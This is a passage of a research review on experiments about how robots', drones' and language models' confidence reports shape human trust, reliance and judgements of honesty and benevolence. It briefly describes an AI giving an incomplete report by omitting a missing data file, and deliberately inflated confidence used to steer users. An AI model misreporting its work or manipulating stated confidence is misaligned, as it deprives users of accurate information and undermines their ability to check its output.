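A later experiment avoided most of these problems by having the same people work with both kinds of robot. For *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military school. Each student completed eight missions, each with a different robot, and four of the robots reported their confidence. Every robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings in its town. The robots also differed in appearance and in whether they acknowledged mistakes.

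The average ability rating was 2.99 for robots without confidence reports and 5.07 for robots with them. The gap was just as large after the first mission, when each student had met only one robot, so it didn't come from comparing one robot with another.

Students rated the reporting robots as more able but followed fewer of the robots' recommendations, 78.9% compared with 89.3%. The students' correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. An experimenter who used compliance to measure trust would have concluded that the reports reduced trust. Wang and colleagues describe the students without reports as over-trusting the robot, but those students relied on it too much even though they rated its ability below the middle of the scale.

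The students had few better options than following a robot they thought was poor, because nothing indicated which of its calls were wrong. The gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 seconds to take off, so wearing it in all 15 buildings would have used up the mission's whole ten minutes.

The published averages also show roughly how people's reliance changed. Every recommendation that a person ignores is either a mistake they have caught or good advice they have wasted. Catching a mistake adds a correct decision, and wasting good advice removes one. With everything as a percentage of all decisions:

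mistakes caught = (correct decisions + recommendations ignored − robot's correct calls) / 2

For the students who saw confidence reports, this gives (85.1 + 21.1 − 80) / 2, or about 13. The table shows the results of the same calculation for both experiments. The 2016 figures are rougher because players who died had to repeat buildings.

| Experiment | Confidence report | Mistakes caught, per 100 decisions | Good advice ignored, per 100 decisions |
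| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, faulty robot | No | 7 of 17 | 19 of 83 |
| 2016, faulty robot | Yes | 12 of 17 | 3 of 83 |
| 2018 | No | Almost none of 20 | 11 of 80 |
| 2018 | Yes | 13 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

In both experiments, people who received confidence reports caught more of the robot's mistakes and followed more of its good advice. The overall compliance rate doesn't show this, because it rose slightly in one experiment and fell in the other.

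Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, list the figures from one of the students' missions. The robot reported 63% confidence in each of its three wrong calls and between 86% and 97% in the others. Students who ignored the robot whenever its confidence was below 80% could get every building right. The penalties also made this cutoff sensible. An injury wasted three minutes and the gear took only 40 seconds, so the gear saved time on average if the chance of danger was above 22%.

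Students followed this perfect strategy in 108 of the roughly 250 missions with confidence reports, and in none of the missions without them. Some were too cautious and rejected good advice because they ignored any recommendation with less than 90% confidence. Without reports, the most common strategy was to obey the robot every time.

The robot's confidence wasn't well calibrated in that mission. None of the calls it made at 63% confidence was right, and its average confidence was 89%, but only 80% of its calls were right. The confidence figures still helped because they were clearly lower for the wrong calls than for the right ones.

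The confidence reports had one bad effect, which was to make students worse at diagnosing the robot's faults. After each mission, the researchers asked them which of its parts needed repair. The average score was 0.41 out of 1 without confidence reports and 0.28 with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who had a percentage to guide them stopped trying to work out what was wrong. The scores are only a rough guide because the two papers disagree about whether the fault was in the camera alone or in the audio and video processing.

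### Overtrust or a fair judgement?

In the 2016 experiment, people rated the faulty robot that reported its confidence almost as able as a perfect robot. They may have overtrusted it because a machine that gives percentages sounds expert. People made a similar mistake in an earlier study. When Dzindolet and colleagues told them in advance why an automated aid might make errors, they trusted it more, even though the explanation couldn't help them spot any particular error.

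Wang and colleagues suggest instead that people rated the robot highly because its reports made it more useful. The larger 2016 paper has good evidence for this. One version of the faulty robot described what its camera and chemical sensor had found, but not what its microphone had picked up. This message was long and technical, but it didn't help people decide what to do when the camera detected no gunmen. They rated this robot's ability at 4.28, almost the same as the robot that gave no explanation. When the message also included the microphone's findings, the rating was 6.07, even though the message gave no confidence percentage.

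The results could also simply mean that people give high ratings to any robot they have succeeded with. People who heard about only two sensors completed 43% of their missions, while those who also heard about the microphone completed 94%.

The wording of the questionnaire makes the high ratings less surprising. According to Gurney and colleagues, the 13 ability items included "The robot is aware of its own limitations" and one about whether the robot could increase the team's performance. Someone could reasonably give the faulty robot full marks on both. Two other items were about the camera, and a high rating on those would be a mistake. If the other 11 items averaged 6.5, an average of only 4.2 on the camera items would produce the overall score of 6.15. Separate results for the camera items would show whether people misjudged the camera, and the students' poor diagnoses suggest that some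 would have.

The difference matters if the robot's circumstances change. If its microphone breaks, a person who knows that the microphone makes up for a bad camera will worry, but a person who simply thinks the robot is good at finding gunmen won't. The robot may then report high confidence even when it is wrong.

### The missing ratings of benevolence

Wang and colleagues left the benevolence and integrity ratings out of both the 2016 and 2018 papers because they had designed the explanations to influence beliefs about ability. That is a fair reason to focus on ability, but a confidence report might also change beliefs it wasn't designed to influence.

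That reason doesn't apply to their pilot study. In *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015) gave some of their 121 participants a robot that described its sensor readings and, when it found danger, added that the gear would "slow you down a little". They included the remark about the gear to show that the robot understood the person's goals, and they meant the whole message to influence beliefs about benevolence as well as ability. This paper too reports only the ability ratings, on which the message had no significant overall effect.

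The 2023 reanalysis provides some of the missing results. Among 199 people from the 2016 data, the version of the robot they worked with accounted for about 5% of the variation in benevolence ratings and 21% in integrity ratings. Gurney and colleagues don't give an average for each version, so it is unclear whether confidence reports raised or lowered either rating. The integrity score is also a poor measure of candour. It came from three items, one about consistency and none about honesty, so a faulty camera alone could lower a robot's score.

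They also analysed a later experiment in which 159 people searched 45 buildings with a robot that learned from its mistakes. Some robots gave only a verdict, some explained it, and some also explained what they had learned. These differences accounted for 15% of the variation in ability ratings and a non-significant 2.5% of the variation in benevolence ratings. This is the best evidence from the game that a self-report can change beliefs about competence while leaving beliefs about benevolence largely unchanged, although the robots' messages contained no confidence figures.

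People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after Gurney and colleagues controlled for the version of the robot and how often people followed it. They interpret this as a bias in which people who do well feel good and credit the robot. But their published figures suggest that people thought worse of the robot when they followed its bad advice, and not when they ignored its good advice. The robot gave everyone the same advice in the later experiment, so the calculation used above can separate mistakes caught from good advice ignored. Catching one more mistake went with a benevolence rating about 0.22 points higher, while ignoring one more piece of good advice went with a difference of less than 0.02. Mood could still be part of the explanation, because dying in the game is probably more annoying than putting on gear unnecessarily.

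If this pattern is causal, a confidence report could make a robot seem kinder just by keeping people out of danger. In that case, a rise in benevolence ratings wouldn't show that people took the robot's candour as a sign of goodwill.

The game could test beliefs about benevolence directly. The robot's software weights its teammate's health and saving time separately, and the 2016 papers point out that lowering the weight on health would make the robot less benevolent. None of these experiments varied the weights, but the students' robot may have revealed its priorities. It called buildings safe with 63% confidence, implying a 37% chance of danger. Going in without the gear would waste an average of 67 seconds, compared with 40 for wearing it. A robot that shared the students' priorities would have recommended the gear. A student who noticed this could have questioned the robot's judgement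 or its concern for their safety.

People's general willingness to trust can't replace the missing ratings. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) used a questionnaire that asks, among other things, how benevolent and honest respondents think people generally are. In two of three datasets from the game, the answers didn't help predict who would follow the robot. In the third, more trusting people followed the robot less. Whether someone followed the robot's first recommendation was a better predictor than the questionnaire.

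### Confidence figures unrelated to the case

An experiment at Arizona State University found a much smaller effect on trust. For *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wolff (2022) recruited 66 volunteers for a simulated search of a building after a disaster. They guided a robot to victims and decided whether each needed a first-aid kit, a medical team, evacuation or nothing. The robot recommended one of these, and in one of the two missions it also reported its confidence. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot.

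Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.34 with confidence reports and 5.20 without them in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. Wolff writes in the thesis's abstract that trust was higher with the reports. However, the difference wasn't significant (p = .121), and Wolff acknowledges that the sample was too small. The score combined answers about the robot's performance, process and purpose, so it doesn't measure beliefs about competence and benevolence separately.

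The confidence figures were probably a bigger problem. They averaged 70%, which matched the robot's accuracy, but the figure for each victim was random, so a report of 90% did not indicate whether that recommendation was right. Participants also learned nothing from the average, because the researchers had already told them the robot was 70% accurate. The scout robot's figures were less accurate on average but much more useful, because they fell when it was wrong.

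Participants followed 70% to 72% of the recommendations, whether or not the robot reported its confidence. Wolff concludes that their reliance was well calibrated because this rate matched the robot's accuracy. But a person who ignored six of 20 recommendations at random would also have followed 70% of them, including about four of the robot's six mistakes.

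## Experiments on accurate and inaccurate confidence in decision aids, vehicles and language models

The confidence figures from Wolff's robot were accurate on average but did not help people judge any particular recommendation. Other researchers have kept a machine's skill the same and compared confidence reports that were accurate, too high or too low. Most of their evidence concerns how competent people believe the machine is and how much they rely on it.

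### Calibration in numbers

Suppose three aids identify the city in a photograph. All three give the same answer for every photograph, so they are equally skilled, but they report different levels of confidence.

| Photographs | Right answers out of 100 | Calibrated aid reports | Overconfident aid reports | Underconfident aid reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 60 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
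| Medium | 70 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Easy | 80 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 70 | 70% | 80% | 60% |

A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps. With *n* answers in a group and *N* in total, the formula is:

error = sum over groups of (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share right|

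The calibrated aid scores 0 and the other two score 0.10. The measure doesn't show whether an aid claims too much or too little.

Researchers also measure discrimination, which is whether an aid's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. One measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. All three aids have the same AUC, 0.61, because adding ten points to every confidence figure doesn't change their order. Even the calibrated aid is therefore rather poor at picking out its own mistakes.

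Miscalibration can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a user would be right 65% of the time on any of these photographs and takes the aid's answer whenever its stated confidence is above 65%. With the calibrated aid, the user keeps their own answer for the hard photographs, takes the aid's for the others, and gets about 72% right. The user takes every answer from the overconfident aid, but only the answers for the easy photographs from the underconfident one, and gets 70% right in both cases. A user who knew about the ten-point error could correct for it and get about 72% right with either one.

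### Pilots and drivers

Early experiments compared a changing confidence report with a fixed reliability figure or an ordinary alarm. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a motion simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

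The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. A pilot who knows the aid's confidence was low has a reason to doubt its advice when the aircraft doesn't recover.

The pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, so both their beliefs about its competence and their use of it improved. These results don't cover the aid's honesty or benevolence. No pilots saw deliberately false confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit depended on the updates being accurate.

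Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* describes a similar comparison with 50 people in a driving simulator. Drivers who saw how uncertain the automation was understood the system better than those with conventional alarms, and their trust was better adjusted to it. With a graded display, drivers can start paying attention earlier than with an alarm that sounds only when the car needs help. The study looked at drivers' behaviour, trust in the system and understanding of it, but its main findings don't report beliefs about its honesty or benevolence separately.

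In another simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, drivers watched the road more or less closely depending on which of several levels of uncertainty the car displayed, and they took over control more safely. But the visual display also added to their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Drivers have to keep looking at such a display to know whether they can safely look away from the road. The benefits the paper reports are in trust calibration, awareness and behaviour, not in drivers' beliefs about the car's honesty or whose interests it serves.

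### Ten points too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) directly varied the AI's calibration. Their 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task people got right 65.1% of the time without help. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. They practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right, filled in a questionnaire, and then did 30 more.

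The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version whose stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, with individual figures up to 15 points above or below the average. They call the 70% version well calibrated because its average confidence matched its accuracy. The usual standard is stricter and requires, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence be right 80% of the time, which this version may not have met.

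Few participants noticed any miscalibration, and most thought the confidence was about right. When a questionnaire asked them to choose between "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident", only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

They had little chance of doing better, since they could compare the AI's answers only with their own. Even with feedback, ten photographs would have been too few, because a perfectly calibrated AI that reported 80% confidence every time would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

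In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also got feedback after each practice photograph and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the round. This time, 76% of those with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident one described it correctly. About a quarter of these participants got it wrong, even though they had read the right description a few minutes earlier.

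The table shows how people used the AI in the two experiments. The columns for corrected and abandoned answers are estimates from the published rates.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration | Trust in its predictions (1 to 7) | Advice adopted | Mistakes corrected, per 30 photographs | Right answers abandoned, per 30 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | No | 4.99 | 40% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
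| 70% | No | 5.17 | 57% | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 80% | No | 5.22 | 70% | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 4.42 | 45% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 5.01 | 59% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | Yes | 4.42 | 46% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs. Li and colleagues report a "disuse rate" of 73% for the calibrated AI in the first experiment. The figures are consistent only if this rate counts every right answer that people didn't switch to, including those they had already given themselves. People therefore switched to a right answer on the other 27% of the 21 photographs, or about 5.7. Their final score was only 3.6 photographs better than their first answers, so they must also have switched away from about 2.1 right answers of their own.

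In the first experiment, the AI's average confidence did not significantly affect people's trust in its predictions, but it strongly affected how much they relied on it. Conlon and colleagues similarly found that robots' reports changed how people shared control but barely changed their ratings of the robots' capability.

People's accuracy improved by about 12 percentage points with the calibrated AI and by about 7 with either the overconfident or the underconfident one. People with the overconfident AI corrected as many of their mistakes as people with the calibrated one, but abandoned more right answers. Those with the underconfident AI abandoned slightly fewer right answers, but missed many chances to correct a mistake.

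### What happened when people knew

Telling people about the miscalibration didn't significantly improve their results. People who knew that their AI was overconfident abandoned fewer right answers, but they also accepted less of its good advice, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

The reaction to the underconfident AI is stranger, because it makes sense to follow an AI more if it is better than its confidence figures suggest. But people's adoption of its advice rose only from 40% to 45%, which wasn't significant, and their trust in its predictions fell by more than half a point. They seem to have treated the miscalibration as a sign that the AI was generally faulty, although they could have corrected for it by adding ten points to each figure.

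The researchers' wording may explain part of this. They illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points and twice the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from every confidence figure would have undervalued the overconfident AI. But they illustrated underconfidence with an AI that claims 70% and is right 90% of the time, which should have led people to overvalue the underconfident AI.

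The comparison between the experiments also has a weakness, because Li and colleagues ran them one after the other and randomly assigned people only within each one. But the second experiment shows the same problem by itself, because people told their AI was miscalibrated, in either direction, trusted its predictions significantly less than people told theirs was well calibrated.

The questionnaire covered the AI's predictions, confidence scores, capability and reliability, but not its honesty or whose interests it served. The only item about honesty came before the task and concerned AI systems in general.

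This makes it hard to say why trust fell. People who learned that an AI overstated its confidence may have thought it boastful, as in the worked example in the theory section, or merely bad at judging itself. Boasting can't explain why they lost trust in the underconfident AI, because a maker who wanted people to rely on it wouldn't have it understate its chances of being right. People more likely doubted its ability to judge itself and took this as evidence about its other abilities. Li and colleagues suggest that a lack of confidence can look like a lack of skill or motivation.

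They also cite Vodrahalli and colleagues, who argue that uncalibrated confidence can sometimes improve the decisions people make with AI. Suppose users give too little weight to a report of 80% confidence. A designer who wanted them to decide well might have the AI report 90% instead. This would be benevolent but not candid, and Li and colleagues warn that someone with different interests could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them. A user who sees only the 90% can't tell whether the designer chose it to help them.

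### Figures compared with explanations

People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much they rely on an AI. A participant who once lived in Chicago might ignore an AI's advice about a photograph of the city, however competent they think the AI is.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. They chose cases that varied in the model's confidence and in how sure people were likely to be of their own answers. They conclude that showing the model's confidence was enough to improve joint accuracy, while explaining its predictions improved people's understanding of the model. Their research questions cover reliance, understanding and trust, but not honesty or benevolence.

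They also summarise earlier work by Zhang and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues, in which confidence figures helped people make decisions at least as much as explanations did. One reason is that a figure is quick to use. To infer a model's confidence from an explanation, the user has to understand the explanation and judge how convincing it should be.

### What readers think a language model knows

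People often have only the wording of a language model's answer to judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence that an answer was right with the confidence the researchers could extract from the model. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

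The researchers measured the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these probabilities. They read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The two main experiments had 301 participants in total, and each judged answers to 40 questions.

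The models' own confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUC scores of about 0.75 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for the trivia. The readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The figures therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' explanations didn't convey.

Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, probably partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who expected the accuracy they were used to from chatbots would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a wide range of confidence should have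 made that easier.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, in explanations of different lengths. Readers' estimates fell with each step down in confidence. Longer explanations raised the estimates, even though they didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were much better calibrated, and readers were better at spotting wrong answers. The researchers selected these cases from existing data rather than running a new experiment, but the result suggests that readers can use honest wording.

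Knowing that an answer was doubtful still didn't help people choose a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. McGuirl and Sarter's instructor pilots could act on a warning because they knew how to handle an aircraft in ice, but someone who knows no physics can only replace the model's doubtful answer with a guess.

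Participants judged the chance that each answer was right, which is a belief about the model's competence on that one answer. The researchers didn't ask about the model's honesty or benevolence.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the explanations sounded too sure. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which also sound more convincing. The other is that a model produces text one piece at a time, so once it has written an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. Both could happen without anyone intending to deceive the reader.

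### The choice of words

A language model's confidence can be expressed in many phrases, and people react to them very differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after each of a long list of phrases. The study used a simulated trivia task with prepared phrases instead of real model output.

| Phrase before the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
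| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so small differences mean little. If so, 13 people relied on "pretty sure" and 20 on "pretty certain". Still, a developer who wanted to express 75% confidence would have trouble choosing between them. These figures measure reliance, not what people thought of the speaker's honesty or goodwill.

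A percentage avoids this ambiguity, but Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, note that people, including experts, often misunderstand numerical uncertainty and tend to find words more intuitive. Their experiment varied whose uncertainty the words expressed, comparing first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" with general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

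The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four were right and four were wrong. One group saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, and a third saw general hedges on half. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

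| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw it did best. Their answers still matched the AI's 58.4% of the time, so an agreement rate of 75% overstates how much people relied on the AI, since they would have given many of the same answers anyway.

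Random hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to check its answers was useful. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm. Among people who saw general hedges, a hedge raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong (from 32.8% to 48.0%) and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right (from 94.8% to 83.1%). If people always reacted this way, the hedge would help only when more than about 43% of the hedged answers were wrong. An accurate AI should hedge only on the answers it is most likely to get wrong.

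General hedges seem to have made people doubt particular answers, while first-person hedges seem to have made them more careful with the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other questions were correct 43.6% of the time. People who had seen general hedges were correct 32.8% of the time, about the same as people who never saw a hedge.

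People's explanations fit this. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges put the uncertainty down to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This comparison is exploratory, but it matters for developers who want people to doubt one answer without losing trust in the rest.

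Kim and colleagues measured trust beliefs with two items each on competence, honesty and benevolence (whether the developers meant well by users). The combined score didn't differ significantly between groups. In the separate results in an appendix, the average of the two competence items was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale with first-person hedges than with none, while the honesty and benevolence ratings didn't show the same drop. Kim and colleagues didn't test the items separately for significance, so this is only a hint that the hedges affected beliefs about competence more than the others.

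First-person hedges significantly reduced people's willingness to depend on the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but general hedges didn't. Willingness to depend is close to trust in the sense of a willingness to be vulnerable.

Kim and colleagues also describe two other experiments. In one, by Radensky and colleagues, a music recommender expressed confidence through words and colours. Accurate confidence signals raised trust the most and didn't encourage people to rely on the system too much, though people might still rely on it too little. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, people's reliance on an AI called ShapeBot depended on whether it wrote "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", and on whether it used "thinks" or "knows". Kim and colleagues summarise the results for trust and reliance, but don't mention separate results for honesty or benevolence.

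### What a model's report can leave out

The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their calibration scores are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026. Many current models also carry out long tasks and then report on what they did, and the accuracy of these reports depends partly on what the models leave out.

A model can mislead a user as much by leaving out information as by overstating its confidence. Suppose someone asks a model to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and one file is missing. If the model gives a total without mentioning the missing file, the user has no reason to check it. The model could even be right to report 99% confidence in its arithmetic. A calibration score for its answers might not reveal the problem, which is that the user wasn't told the total covered only 11 months.

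Instructions can also change what a model reports about itself. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, instructed the same models to write that they were "sure" or "not sure". Two products built on one model may give it different instructions, so a user who learned to trust its reports in one product could be wrong to trust them in the other.

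## Experiments on whether admitting uncertainty suggests honesty or goodwill

If a drone reports that it is only 60% sure it can jam a radar, its operator may think it less capable but more honest. In the theory section's worked example, this admission also made the operator more confident that the machine serves the user's interests, but only because the operator assumed that machines built to serve their users are more often candid. Few experiments have tested these predictions, because most researchers who vary a machine's stated confidence ask people only about its competence.

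Admitting uncertainty could improve people's opinion of a machine in three ways. They may think it more honest. They may think it has more goodwill towards them, since a maker who only wanted people to use the machine would probably have it hide its uncertainty. Or they may just find it more useful, because knowing when it is uncertain helps them decide when to check its answers, and so rate it highly on everything. A driver can be grateful for a satnav that flags doubtful directions without thinking it honest or kind.

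### What a decisive experiment would measure

To tell these effects apart, researchers need separate ratings of a machine's ability, honesty and goodwill. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) has suitable items on whether an AI assistant has the user's best interests in mind, is honest, and has the expertise to analyse a Reddit post. But its honesty group also includes an item on whether the assistant gives unbiased information. An assistant that admitted its data were biased would deserve a low rating on that item, even though the admission was honest.

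The scale in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has two items each on competence, honesty and good intentions. One honesty item is about whether the system is truthful in providing information, and someone might answer no just because its answers were wrong. Both items on good intentions are about why people developed the system, so they could fail to measure beliefs about the machine itself.

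A machine that expresses doubt and then fails has made a fairly good forecast, so people who rate it only after they know the result may be rewarding its accuracy. Researchers should therefore ask for ratings both before and after people learn the result.

Researchers could rule out usefulness as an explanation by showing some participants the machine's confidence only after they decide. These participants would learn just as much about its honesty, but too late for the information to help them. Researchers could separate honesty from goodwill by varying what the maker gains when the machine admits doubt. For example, they could tell only half the users of the car-fault app described earlier that a garage owns it. When the app admits doubt, the users who were told may think it just as honest but less concerned with their interests.

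The scout robot's average benevolence ratings remain unpublished, and each experiment that comes closer to the question leaves out part of this design.

### A drone that admits doubt before a mistake

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Participants watched first-person videos of a search of two abandoned buildings. A different drone scouted each building and reported whether the next area was safe. Only one drone also reported how certain it was.

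On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, and the version that stated its certainty said it was 80% certain. On the second floor it wrongly reported, with 70% certainty, that the area was clear, and the searcher came upon a thief, who ran away, or a smoking bomb, which didn't explode. Half the participants then heard the drone blame a faulty camera and apologize for putting them in danger, while the others heard nothing. On the third floor the drone reported, with 75% certainty, that the area was clear.

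Participants rated their trust after the correct warning, after the mistake, and after the third report, before they knew whether that report was right.

| Average trust (1 to 6) | Civilians | Soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the correct warning | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| After the mistake | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the third report | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Drone that stated its certainty, all ratings | 3.62 | 3.54 |
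| Drone that gave plain reports, all ratings | 3.36 | 3.35 |

Both groups trusted the drone that stated its certainty significantly more overall. Among the civilians, trust in the two drones was almost equal before the mistake. Afterwards, trust was 0.43 points higher for the drone that had stated its certainty, and still 0.35 points higher at the end. The apology also helped the civilians' trust recover. Their trust rose by 0.80 points between the second and third ratings with an apology, and by 0.34 without one.

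Among the soldiers, stating certainty didn't significantly soften the effect of the mistake, and the apology had no significant effect. Some soldiers explained afterwards that they might say "I was wrong" to a comrade, but would rarely say "I am sorry". That could plausibly explain why the apology failed, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. Kox and colleagues analysed the groups separately, and the test of whether stated certainty softened the mistake's effect gave p = .040 for civilians and p = .092 for soldiers. Results that close could easily come from the same underlying effect. The groups also differed in gender, since all the soldiers were men, compared with just over half of the civilians.

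The trust score combined eight items, including "The drone provides good advice", which concerns competence, and "The drone cares about my wellbeing", which concerns benevolence. Kox and colleagues averaged all eight because the answers formed a single factor. The civilians' nearly equal scores before the mistake could therefore mean that the percentage did not affect their beliefs, or that it made the drone seem more caring but less capable. The average ratings for the wellbeing item alone would help to show which.

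Participants only watched the search, so they couldn't have used the 70% figure to avoid the thief or the bomb, and the drone didn't earn their trust by helping them do better. But they may have expected less of it. A drone that says it is 70% sure should be wrong fairly often, so one mistake is weak evidence against it. Kox and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged a robot's mistake less harshly if they had heard beforehand that the task was difficult for it. People could react this way without thinking the robot is honest or kind.

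*Can we forgive a robotic teammate?* (Kreiter, 2023) used the same design with 39 participants. Neither stated uncertainty nor an apology significantly affected trust over time, although participants preferred the drone that stated its uncertainty. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kox and colleagues found.

### Honesty about doubt and openness about bias

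Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) focused more on perceived honesty in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*. They asked 160 people to estimate the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. For each dish, participants chose one of four figures, and then an AI assistant chose one and explained why. Participants ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate the dish better than them. They then submitted either their own answer or the AI's, gaining 10 points if it was right and losing 10 if it was wrong. After seeing the correct figure, they could adjust a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

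The AI was right about 11 of the 15 dishes in every group, but its explanations differed. One group of 40 people read explanations that emphasised honesty, describing what the AI was unsure of and what its confidence figure meant. Another group read explanations that emphasised transparency, describing how the AI had reached its answer. A third group read explanations about possible bias, which Mehrotra and colleagues call fairness explanations. For one Indian curry, for example, the AI reported that all the people who had labelled the ingredients were from Western countries and that none was listed as a chef. The remaining group read a shorter explanation that didn't mention any principle.

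The honesty explanations raised the trust meter most. According to the paper's statistical model, trust after a wrong answer was about 8 points higher with these explanations than with the short ones. The model implies a difference of only about 3 points after a right answer, so the honesty explanations mainly reduced the loss of trust after mistakes. Neither the transparency nor the fairness explanations raised the meter significantly. However, the honesty group scored only about 4 points higher than the fairness group, a difference too small to be reliable with 40 people in each group.

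Mehrotra and colleagues also measured appropriate trust, which they defined for each dish by comparing whose calorie estimate was closer to the correct figure, who the participant thought was better at estimating it, and whose answer the participant submitted. Suppose a dish has 97 calories, the participant guesses 66 and the AI guesses 143. The participant is closer, so their trust is appropriate if they think they are better and submit their own answer, even though it loses them 10 points. They overtrust the AI if they think it is better and submit its answer. If the AI had been closer, they would have undertrusted it by thinking themselves better and submitting their own answer.

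Some people submitted the answer of the party they thought was worse. Mehrotra and colleagues call this inconsistency. They count the outcome as good if the submitted answer was at least as close to the correct one as the other party's answer, and bad otherwise.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome | Undertrust | Overtrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
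| Short | 42% | 33% | 8% | 12% | 5% |
| Honesty | 43% | 29% | 7% | 16% | 5% |
| Transparency | 41% | 30% | 7% | 15% | 7% |
| Fairness | 55% | 22% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

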